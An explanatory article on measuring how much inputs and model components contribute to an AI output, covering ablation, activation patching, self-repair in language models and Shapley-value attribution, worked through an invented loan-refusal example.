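# Measuring how much each input or component contributes to an AI decision, and using the results to decide what to fix first

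## What it means for a part to contribute to a decision

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or a loan application into a credit score. Most current models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, so nobody can simply read off why a given input led to a given output. Attribution estimates, as a number, how much each piece of the input or each working part of the program contributed to the result. People use these numbers to explain decisions, to check whether a model relies on something it ought to ignore, and to choose what to fix when an output is wrong. Choosing what to fix is the most demanding use, because a number that correctly describes a decision can still be a poor guide to repairing it.

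Features are the pieces of an input, such as an applicant's income, a region of pixels, or a passage of text. A component is a part of the system that does some of the computing, such as a layer of a neural network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use "attribution score" to mean the number a method assigns to a feature or component as its influence on a stated output. Separate research communities have mostly studied features and components, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these communities use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

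Many systems now in use contain more than one model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines a compound AI system as one that handles its tasks with multiple interacting components, which may be language models, search engines, code interpreters or tools that fetch documents. The term comes from a post by the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group, according to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025). Lee and colleagues represent such a system as a graph in which each node applies its own operation to the outputs of other nodes and passes the result along. A single component in this graph can be a whole model, and a mistake at one node may become apparent only several nodes later.

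An explanation can cover one output or many. A customer wants to know why the bank turned down their application, while the bank's risk officer wants to know what the model relies on across thousands of applications. The answers can differ, because a feature that has little effect on average can still determine a single decision. *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models* (Molnar, König and colleagues) separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour.

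Explaining a score is also different from explaining a decision. A bank's model produces a score, which the bank then compares with a threshold to make its decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) includes a constructed example in which one of three features has the largest weight in the score (10 points out of 22) but no effect on the decision, because the other two always put the score over the threshold on their own.

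### A refused loan

The running example is an invented bank. A document reader extracts each applicant's income from a payslip, a lookup tool fetches the applicant's debts from a credit file, and a scoring model combines these figures with some other details into a score. The bank approves applicants who score 60 or above. An ordinary applicant, with ordinary income and debts, scores exactly 60.

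An applicant who is ordinary in every respect scores 30, and the bank refuses the loan. The income and debt figures on file are both wrong, because the payslip reader entered too low an income and the lookup tool attached someone else's debts. The application form also includes a postcode, which the model does not use.

| Income on file | Debt on file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 60 | Approve |
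| Low | Ordinary | 50 | Refuse |
| Ordinary | High | 50 | Refuse |
| Low | High | 30 | Refuse |

Adding either false figure to the ordinary application lowers the score by 10 points, while correcting either one on the refused application raises it by 20. The model is the same in both cases, but a low income lowers the score more when the debt is also high. Together, the two errors lower the score by 30 points, 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is called an interaction.

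*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) expresses any output as a reference output plus the separate effect of each feature and the interactions among features. For the refused loan, that gives 30 = 60 − 10 − 10 − 10. The paper reports that 14 popular attribution methods amount to different rules for assigning these effects to features. The separate effects seem easy to assign, but the last 10 points come from the interaction between the two features, and the table doesn't show how to assign them.

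### Four questions about one refusal

Someone who wants to know how much the low income "contributed" could be asking any of these:

- What changes if one takes the low income out and leaves everything else in place?
- What share of the 30 lost points goes to the low income?
- Did the low income cause the refusal?
- What would the bank gain by repairing whatever produced it?

A part's removal effect is the change that results from taking it out. Removing the applicant's income means replacing it with the ordinary value, which raises the score by 20 points. Removing the debt in the same way also raises it by 20. The two removal effects add up to 40 points, although the applicant lost only 30, because each removal also undoes the interaction between income and debt, so the sum includes that interaction twice.

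We could also measure from the other end, by adding the low income to an ordinary application. That gives a contribution of 10 points instead of 20, and it is an equally real fact about the model. The gap reflects an old distinction between what is sufficient for a result and what is necessary for it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature's value by how often changing that feature alone changes the output, and its sufficiency by how hard it is to change the output while that feature stays fixed. The low income is sufficient for the refusal, since the score is still only 50 with an ordinary debt, but it is not necessary, since the high debt produces a refusal without it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends both notions to sets of features and examines when they agree. They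 disagree in the loan case, because either false figure is enough to keep the refusal in place, and only removing both brings the score back to 60.

The shares must add up to the total of 30 points, and the two false figures play matching roles, so an even-handed rule gives each of them 15. Shapley values, a method from game theory, give the same answer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call the adding-up requirement completeness. They warn that under the popular methods that satisfy it, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In the loan example, the 15-point share also doesn't match the effect of any single change, since adding or removing either figure, in any order, moves the score by 10 or 20 points.

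The biologist Richard Lewontin thought such divisions were a mistake because, when causes interact, nobody can assign each its own quantity of a single event (Lewontin, 2006, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article). If two men lay bricks, he observes, one can count the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Deng and colleagues are more favourable to dividing credit. They regard the Shapley value as well founded because it is the only rule that meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. The two positions are compatible. The conditions identify one way of splitting the 10 shared points, and a bank that needs an itemised account adding up to 30 has good reason to adopt it, but they do not make the split a measurement. Deng and colleagues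 also note that there is no ground truth against which to check an attribution.

Causation is a separate question, and the obvious test for it fails here. Under the but-for test used in law, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. If only the income or only the debt is corrected, the bank still refuses. By this test neither error caused the refusal, which is hard to accept when the file contains no other error. Halpern (2014) discusses the same puzzle in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, using a forest fire in which lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down.

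Halpern's remedy, developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to let the other circumstances vary within limits. The low income counts as a cause because the refusal would have depended on it if the debt had been ordinary, and by the same reasoning the high debt is a cause too. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern grade causes by a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends directly on the cause. A voter on the winning side of an 11–0 election has degree 1/6, since five other votes would have to switch first. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. For each false figure in the loan file, N is 1 because the other figure would have to be corrected first, so the degree is 1/2.

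That 1/2 is not a share, because the degrees don't have to add up to 1. For the six voters in the close election, they add up to 6. Halpern also stresses that any such verdict holds only relative to a chosen list of variables. If the list omits smoking, smoking cannot turn out to be a cause of anyone's lung cancer. Similarly, a bank that lists only the applicant's data as possible causes will never find the fault in its lookup tool.

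Contribution can also mean the gain from a repair. Correcting one figure raises the applicant's score from 30 to 50, but the bank still refuses the application. Correcting both figures brings approval. If the bank lowered the pass mark to 40 without changing the model, every score in the table would stay the same, as would the removal effects of 20 and the shares of 15. But correcting either figure alone would then bring approval, and each error's degree of responsibility would rise from 1/2 to 1.

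Dividing up the decision instead of the score does not solve this problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried it on two examples that match the two pass marks. In one, the decision changes only if two features change together; in the other, changing either is enough. Each feature got an importance weight of one half in both examples. They propose looking instead for the smallest sets of features whose correction flips the decision. At a pass mark of 60, the loan has one such set, income and debt together. At 40 it has two, income by itself and debt by itself. These sets are much more useful than two equal weights to someone with a list of possible corrections.

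The postcode correctly gets zero on all four counts, because the model never reads it. But an analyst who had only the bank's records might find that postcode predicts refusal fairly well, if people on low incomes cluster in certain districts. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, address such conflicts by asking what it would mean for a feature not to matter. A feature might have no statistical association with the outcome, add nothing to a prediction once the other features are known, leave the model's output unchanged whatever its value, or have no causal effect. A feature can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, if the outcome is "exactly one head" in two fair coin tosses, each toss alone has no association with the outcome, yet the two together determine it. Raskutti and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct definition of importance,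 and they show that the choice of definition matters outside statistics. One common standard of fairness requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race, and a model can violate it without reading that attribute.

### Choosing what to repair

Epidemiologists have faced a version of this confusion for decades. Their attributable fraction is the difference between a whole population's risk of disease and the risk among people not exposed to some factor, divided by the whole population's risk. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, found that it is commonly read as either the proportion of disease that the factor causes or the proportion that would disappear if the exposure did. Fractions calculated one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%, because preventing any one of several joint causes can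 prevent the same case. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives an example from the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study, in which five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer, including smoking and alcohol, had fractions totalling 115.8%. The removal effects in the loan file likewise add up to 40 points, although the loss was only 30.

Levine mainly objects that some people prioritize health risks by attributable fraction without naming any intervention, even though the benefit depends on the intervention. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality very differently from reducing it through liposuction. Lewontin makes a related point about heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Even when heritability is 100%, a simple change in the environment might transform the trait.

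"Fix the income" could mean different repairs. A clerk could correct the number for one applicant, or an engineer could replace the document reader, which would change the figures for everyone who sends in a payslip and might introduce new mistakes. A part's repair value is how much repairing it improves the whole system's performance, so it is undefined until someone specifies the repair.

This matters most when there is time for only one repair. Suppose a second applicant should score 62, but an error in the recorded length of employment lowers the score by 4 points, and the bank refuses the application at 58. An engineer who ranks faults by removal effect will put the income and debt errors first, at 20 points each, and the employment error third. Yet fixing the employment record would get one of these two applicants approved, while fixing only the document reader would get neither approved.

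## The effect of removing a part

Taking the false income out of the refused application raised its score from 30 to 50. In general, let f(x) be a system's output on the input x, and let f(x; i ← r) be its output when part i takes the value r and the system computes everything else as usual. The removal effect of part i is

f(x; i ← r) − f(x)

which comes to 50 − 30 = 20 for the income. The value r is the replacement value. The formula needs one because a scoring model with an income field cannot run with nothing in that field, and the same goes for the pixels of an image and for most parts inside a model.

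Occlusion applies the formula to features. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird". An analyst notes the score for that label, covers a small square with grey, runs the model again and subtracts the first score from the second. Repeating this with the square in every position shows which regions the score depends on. Deng and colleagues place occlusion in a family of methods that mask a feature and average the resulting change over different choices of what else is visible. Occlusion measures the change only with everything else visible, so it needs one extra run per region.

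Measuring the removal effect of a component requires access to the model's internal values. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, and at the end the model converts this total into logits, one score for each possible next word. Ablation overwrites a component's output with a replacement value while the model runs. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure along these lines:

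1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved Louvre value. Every later component then works from the altered total.
4. Record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components.

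A change of 0.8 logits is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often express it as a fraction of the gap between the two original runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, uses (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where the clean run is the one with the desired behaviour. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored that behaviour. By this measure, correcting the income on the refused application recovers two thirds of the lost score, since (50 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 2/3.

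### Choosing a replacement value

The bank could replace the false income with several other figures. Suppose its model gives the refused applicant, whose recorded debt stays high, these scores:

| Income in place of the false figure | Score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | −20 |
| The average over all applicants | 54 | +24 |
| Another applicant's, picked at random | 38 | +8 |
| The correct figure | 50 | +20 |

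Replacing the low income with zero makes it appear to have helped the applicant, because the model treats an income of zero as extreme poverty rather than missing information. The average income is higher than a typical one because a few high earners pull it up. A random draw can give a different number each time, so that method needs many draws. Only the correct figure gives a matched counterfactual, an application that differs from the original only in the error.

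The other three can also produce an application unlike any the model learned from, such as one that lists zero income and ten years of full-time work, or one that gives a student a surgeon's salary. The measured effect then reflects both the importance of income and the model's response to an unusual input. Covering the middle of a photograph with a grey square causes the same problem.

Zero is an especially arbitrary replacement value for internal components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has no special meaning as an activation and consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that can occur, which favours using values from real runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that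 score other models' answers, recommends zeros only when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

Replacing a component's output with zeros distorts the result partly because a transformer divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head of a small model, on the 2% of words where that head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with zeros caused the amplification on every one of these words, compared with 98.75% for averages and 90.66% for random samples. For another head, using zeros could raise the correct word's logit even when the head's own output had been raising it.

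*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all of these replacements on one scale. It studies neurons that carry a language model's judgment of whether a statement is true. If such a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it, setting it to 2 cancels the signal and setting it to 1 reverses it. Setting it to 0 goes twice as far past neutral as the reversal does, although the experimenter meant only to remove the signal. The dataset average is close to neutral overall but not for each statement, and a randomly sampled value depends on which example is drawn. With zero, average and random replacements alike, the size of the intervention depends on the data and differs from one prompt to the next.

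Matched inputs avoid much of this, though they take work to construct. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's numerical estimates towards it. The control prompt replaces the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens, the units in which a model reads text. The two prompts therefore line up position by position and differ only in the number.

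Patching between a matched pair of inputs finds only the components that deal with the difference between them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads, and the other is the same question about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that register that the answer should be a country. Those components would score zero even though they are essential to the answer.

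### Breaking and restoring

Patching can be done in two ways, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising starts from a run that works and puts a corrupted value into one part, which identifies parts that are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising starts from a run that fails and puts one correct value back, which identifies parts that are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

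The bank example shows how much the results can differ. At a pass mark of 60, an applicant needs both an ordinary income and an ordinary debt. At a pass mark of 40, either is enough. The working run is the ordinary application, and the broken run is the refused one, with both figures wrong.

| System | Break one figure in the working run | Restore one figure in the broken run |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must pass | Refused | Still refused |
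| Either check is enough | Still approved | Approved |

If either check is enough, removing just one has no effect, so an analyst who only removes parts would wrongly conclude that neither matters. An analyst who only restores parts would make the same mistake when both checks must pass, because restoring just one has no effect. A patched part may hold relevant information that has no effect until a second part also changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far in treating an unchanged output after patching as a sign that the information is encoded elsewhere.

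Both arrangements occur in real models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the mismatch to classify connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model often used in such research. They labelled a connection AND if only breaking revealed it, OR if only restoring did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. In the AND group, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, while in the OR group removing one did very little. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts. However, if one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

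When the output is a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, the effect of breaking a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction with the rest of the model, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The interaction is zero if the effects simply add. In the loan example, breaking the income lowers the score by 10 points and restoring it raises the score by 20. The interaction is therefore −10, the same 10 points that the separate effects of the two errors could not account for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also bound the interaction's size by the product of how far the component's value moves between the two inputs, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how sharply the rest of the model curves.

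The two directions, breaking and restoring, therefore agree when the paired inputs are similar. When the corrupted prompt changed a single word from singular to plural, both directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium on a task with less similar prompts. In that task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The corrupted prompt uses unrelated names and repeats none of them.

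In GPT-2 small, the two experiments rank individual heads differently. Restoring one head that copies the right name into the answer gained 2.575 logits, more than restoring any other head, but breaking it lost only 0.294, which put it twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name did almost nothing when restored alone, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name to detect, yet all nine ranked among the top 26 of 144 heads when broken. A list of the most important heads from either experiment alone would leave out heads that the task relies on.

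### When later layers compensate

When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often change their outputs in a way that makes up for the loss, so redundancy is not limited to fixed pairs of interchangeable parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) documented this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the removal effect as defined above, in which later layers recompute. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. In the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70% of the lost logit, partly because another attention layer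 contributed more and partly because late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The amplification described earlier accounted for up to about 30% of the repair. They doubted that any single mechanism would explain the rest.

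Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is a misleading name for how later parts respond when an earlier one is removed. They propose that some later parts always oppose the earlier one, and that removing it simply ends this opposition. In four models from different families, they varied the strength of the signal in the neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each strength. For 68 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer, so it does not establish what happens in longer text.

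Two other findings from 2026 partly fit this account. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse some of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been removed. But GPT-2 lacks this pattern, and it is one of the models in which researchers first found backup heads, so the pattern cannot be the whole explanation. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three supposed backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were present, but the effect of another rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the main heads were removed.

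The dispute affects how to interpret a small removal effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a later part was already subtracting 0.7 in response to the head in the intact model, then 0.3 accurately measures their combined effect. If another head compensated for the removal, then 0.3 greatly understates the removed head's contribution. The total removal effect is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the later parts before and after the removal.

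Compensation also varies with model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the names task, enough heads were removed from each model to take away a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than compensated, and the margin for the right name rose by about 0.05 logits. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits. The main reason was that the small model had about 1.1 logits of standing suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the large one. Removal effects in small models may therefore be a poor guide to those in large ones, at least for this task.

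Damage other than deletion can also trigger the effect. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Removing many parts at random

Removing parts in groups can expose redundancy that single removals miss, but n parts have 2ⁿ possible groups, which is over a million for 20 passages of text. A common compromise is to remove random groups and fit a simple model to the results. For run j, let zⱼᵢ be 1 if part i stays in and 0 if it is out, and let yⱼ be the output. Linear regression finds the intercept b and the weights wᵢ that minimise

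Σⱼ (b + Σᵢ wᵢzⱼᵢ − yⱼ)²

Each weight estimates how much its part adds to the output when present, so the estimated removal effect is −wᵢ.

LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, does this for features. It samples altered versions of a single input, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a simple model to the real model's outputs. In Deng and colleagues' general form, the fit minimises the mismatch between the two models near the input, plus a penalty for the simple model's complexity. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

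ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to a language model's context, meaning the documents or other text it receives along with a question. It splits the context into passages such as sentences, removes random subsets of them, and measures how probable the model's original answer remains each time. It then fits a regression that gives each passage a weight, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero. This leaves a short list of passages that the answer appears to depend on.

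In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) use such a regression for a model's components and call the method COAR. They acknowledge that a sum of fixed effects is not guaranteed to describe a network with many interactions between components. So they test the fit by predicting the outputs for new random removals and correlating those predictions with the model's actual outputs.

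The loan file is small enough that a linear model can be fitted by hand. Keeping or correcting each of the two false figures gives four runs. The application scores 60 with both figures corrected, 50 with either one corrected, and 30 with neither corrected. The best linear fit has an intercept of 62.5 and a weight of −15 for each false figure, and it misses every score by 2.5 points. If the analyst never corrects more than one figure at a time, the weights become −20. That fit matches the three remaining runs exactly but predicts 70 for the fully corrected application, which actually scores 60. The weights depend on how many parts each run removes, and a close fit to small removals is no evidence that the model will predict the effect of large ones.

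Fitting the decision instead of the score has the same problem that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found when they divided credit for decisions among the inputs. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the fit includes all four runs, each false figure gets a weight of −1/2 at both pass marks, so the weights cannot be used to tell the two systems apart.

Heavy redundancy can hide important parts completely. Suppose several passages in a context state the same fact, any one of them is enough for the right answer, and each run drops each passage independently with probability 1/2. A passage then makes a difference only when all the other copies are gone, so each gets a weight of 1/4 if there are three copies and 1/512 if there are ten. A penalty on small weights would probably remove all ten from the list, even though the answer depends entirely on them.

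A linear fit also fails when a part helps in one setting and harms in another. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads known to perform the task, which lowered the margin for the right name by 4.75 logits. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. An additive model predicts a loss of 6.19 from removing all 144, but the actual loss was 3.68, less than from removing the 26 alone. The other 118 heads therefore raise the margin when the 26 are present and lower it by 1.08 logits when they are absent, so no single weight can describe their contribution.

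## Dividing an output into shares with Shapley values

When parts interact, the effect of each depends on which others are already in place. On the refused loan application, the low income removes 10 points if the debt is ordinary and 20 if the debt is high. Giving each part a single figure, so that the figures add up to the 30 lost points, requires a rule for dividing the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and must split it. Attribution methods apply his rule by treating features or components as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

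The rule requires a number for every possible group of parts. Let N be the set of all n parts, and let the value function v(S) give the output when only the parts in group S are present. On the loan application, a figure is present if it has the value on file and absent if the ordinary value replaces it. The output is 30 with every figure present and 60 with every figure absent, so the amount to divide is v(N) − v(∅) = 30 − 60 = −30.

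### Four conditions and one rule

Shapley's rule rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is completeness under an older name.
- **Symmetry:** two parts get equal shares if they make the same difference to every group that contains neither of them.
- **Null player:** a part that makes no difference to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

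Only one rule meets all four. It gives part i the share

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula is easier to read as a story about arrivals. The parts arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets the change in output that occurs when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders, and the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the parts in S arrived before part i.

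The two false figures can come in either order. If the income comes first, it gets −10 and the debt gets −20. If the debt comes first, it gets −10 and the income gets −20. Each figure's share is the average, −15. The model never uses the postcode, so the postcode changes nothing wherever it comes in the order, and its share is 0.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same rule to divide credit among language models that work as a team. Their derivation shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Any value function, like the loan's score, is a sum of separate effects, each belonging to one part, and interactions, each belonging to a group. Additivity lets us divide each of these terms separately. The null-player condition gives nothing to parts outside the group, symmetry gives the members equal shares,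 and efficiency makes the shares add up to the whole term. So each false figure gets its own −10 plus half of the joint −10.

The Banzhaf index, best known as a measure of voting power, averages the changes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) as the Shapley value does, but it gives every group the same weight. Deng and colleagues put both in the same family as occlusion. Suppose a system produces an output of 1 if all three of its parts work and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each part 1/3. The Banzhaf index gives each part 1/4, because a part makes a difference to only one of the four groups it could join, so the scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1. Someone who doesn't need the scores to add up to the output has no particular reason to prefer Shapley's weights.

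### What it means for a feature to be absent

The loan calculation uses a fixed replacement for each absent figure. SHAP, the software and method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, averages over many replacements instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common value functions for a model f and an input x:

| Version | Where the absent features get their values | v(S) |
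|---|---|---|
| Single reference | One chosen input x′ | f(x_S, x′_rest) |
| Marginal, or interventional | The data, ignoring the features that are present | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional, or observational | Only cases that match the features that are present | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Researchers have argued about which is right since shortly after SHAP appeared.

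Suppose that in the bank's records, postcode and income on file always go together, so that either reveals the other, and that neither is related to debt. An analyst includes the postcode among the features. When the postcode is present and the income is absent, the marginal version draws an income from all applicants, so the postcode makes no difference. The conditional version draws only from applicants with that postcode, all of whom have the low income, so the score falls just as it would if the income were present. To keep the earlier figures, assume that an unknown income or debt has the same effect on the score as an ordinary one. The conditional version then gives these changes:

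| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Income, postcode, debt | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Debt, income, postcode | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Debt, postcode, income | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Postcode, debt, income | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−6.67** | **−16.67** | **−6.67** |

The postcode, which the model never uses, now has the same share as the income. The debt's share has also grown, from −15 to −16.67, only because the analyst added a column. With nine columns that each reveal the income, the debt would get −19. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the general result in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different figures if one counts a sensitive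 feature and its perfect proxy as one feature and the other counts them as two.

#### The case for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the absent fields should vary as they do in the data overall, whatever the present fields contain. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Real income may be tied to where a person lives, but the score depends only on the numbers in the fields, and changing one field does not change the others.

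Their example is a model that outputs its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, on data in which the inputs are either both 0 or both 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, compared with an average of 1/2. The marginal version gives the whole difference of 1/2 to x₁, while the conditional version gives 1/4 to each feature, although x₂ has no effect on the model's output. This does not formally break the null-player condition. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also explains, the axioms apply to the value function, and x₂ does change the value function under the conditional version. But a user who hears that SHAP gives zero to irrelevant features will probably assume this means features the model doesn't use.

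Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which are hard to estimate, so they used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages, and that estimating the conditional averages more accurately makes it worse.

#### The case for the conditional version

Marginal averaging runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the third feature independently almost always creates an input in which it no longer equals that product, and the model has learned nothing about such inputs. They also cite an attack by Slack and coauthors, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination.

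For similar reasons, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) adopts the conditional version for programs that choose actions based on the state of their surroundings. It argues that a program's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that giving unused features a share of zero matters little because trained models use nearly all their features to some degree. The second argument is weaker than the first, because a model might use the postcode very slightly and the conditional version would still give it a large share due to its connection with income.

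The conditional version can also reveal indirect influence. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but the conditional version still gave it a share because it is correlated with features the model uses. This looks like a mistake for body mass index, but an auditor would want to know about the connection if the omitted feature were race. The paper adds that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

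#### Choosing between them

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data, and they tested both on a task of each kind. For the model task, they trained a credit-risk model on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For the data task, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit among correlated genes, including those the sparse model had not picked.

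The loan result was certain in advance. In a linear model where feature i has weight βᵢ and average μᵢ, its marginal share is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average, so no ranking can do better than the marginal one on this test. The example does show that conditional shares can mislead when the task is to change the model's inputs. Correcting the postcode would gain the applicant nothing, despite its conditional share of −6.67.

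In one compromise, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, Frye and coauthors drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If income determines where people live, only the first three orders in the table count, so the postcode gets 0, the income −13.33 and the debt −16.67. This method requires causal knowledge that the analyst may not have. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes another compromise, which keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to realistic inputs.

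The marginal version is the better starting point for choosing repairs to a system's inputs, because a repair changes what the model receives. A single matched reference, such as the same application with correct figures, is better still when one exists, because the shares then add up to the loss that the errors caused.

### Computing the shares

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ groups, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The marginal version averages each value over background examples, so using 100 examples would require over 100 billion model runs.

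The simplest shortcut is to sample orders. The program picks a random order, adds the features one by one, records the change at each step, and repeats. The changes within an order always add up to the full difference, so the estimated shares satisfy efficiency even if the program samples only a few orders. The individual shares still contain random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many orders.

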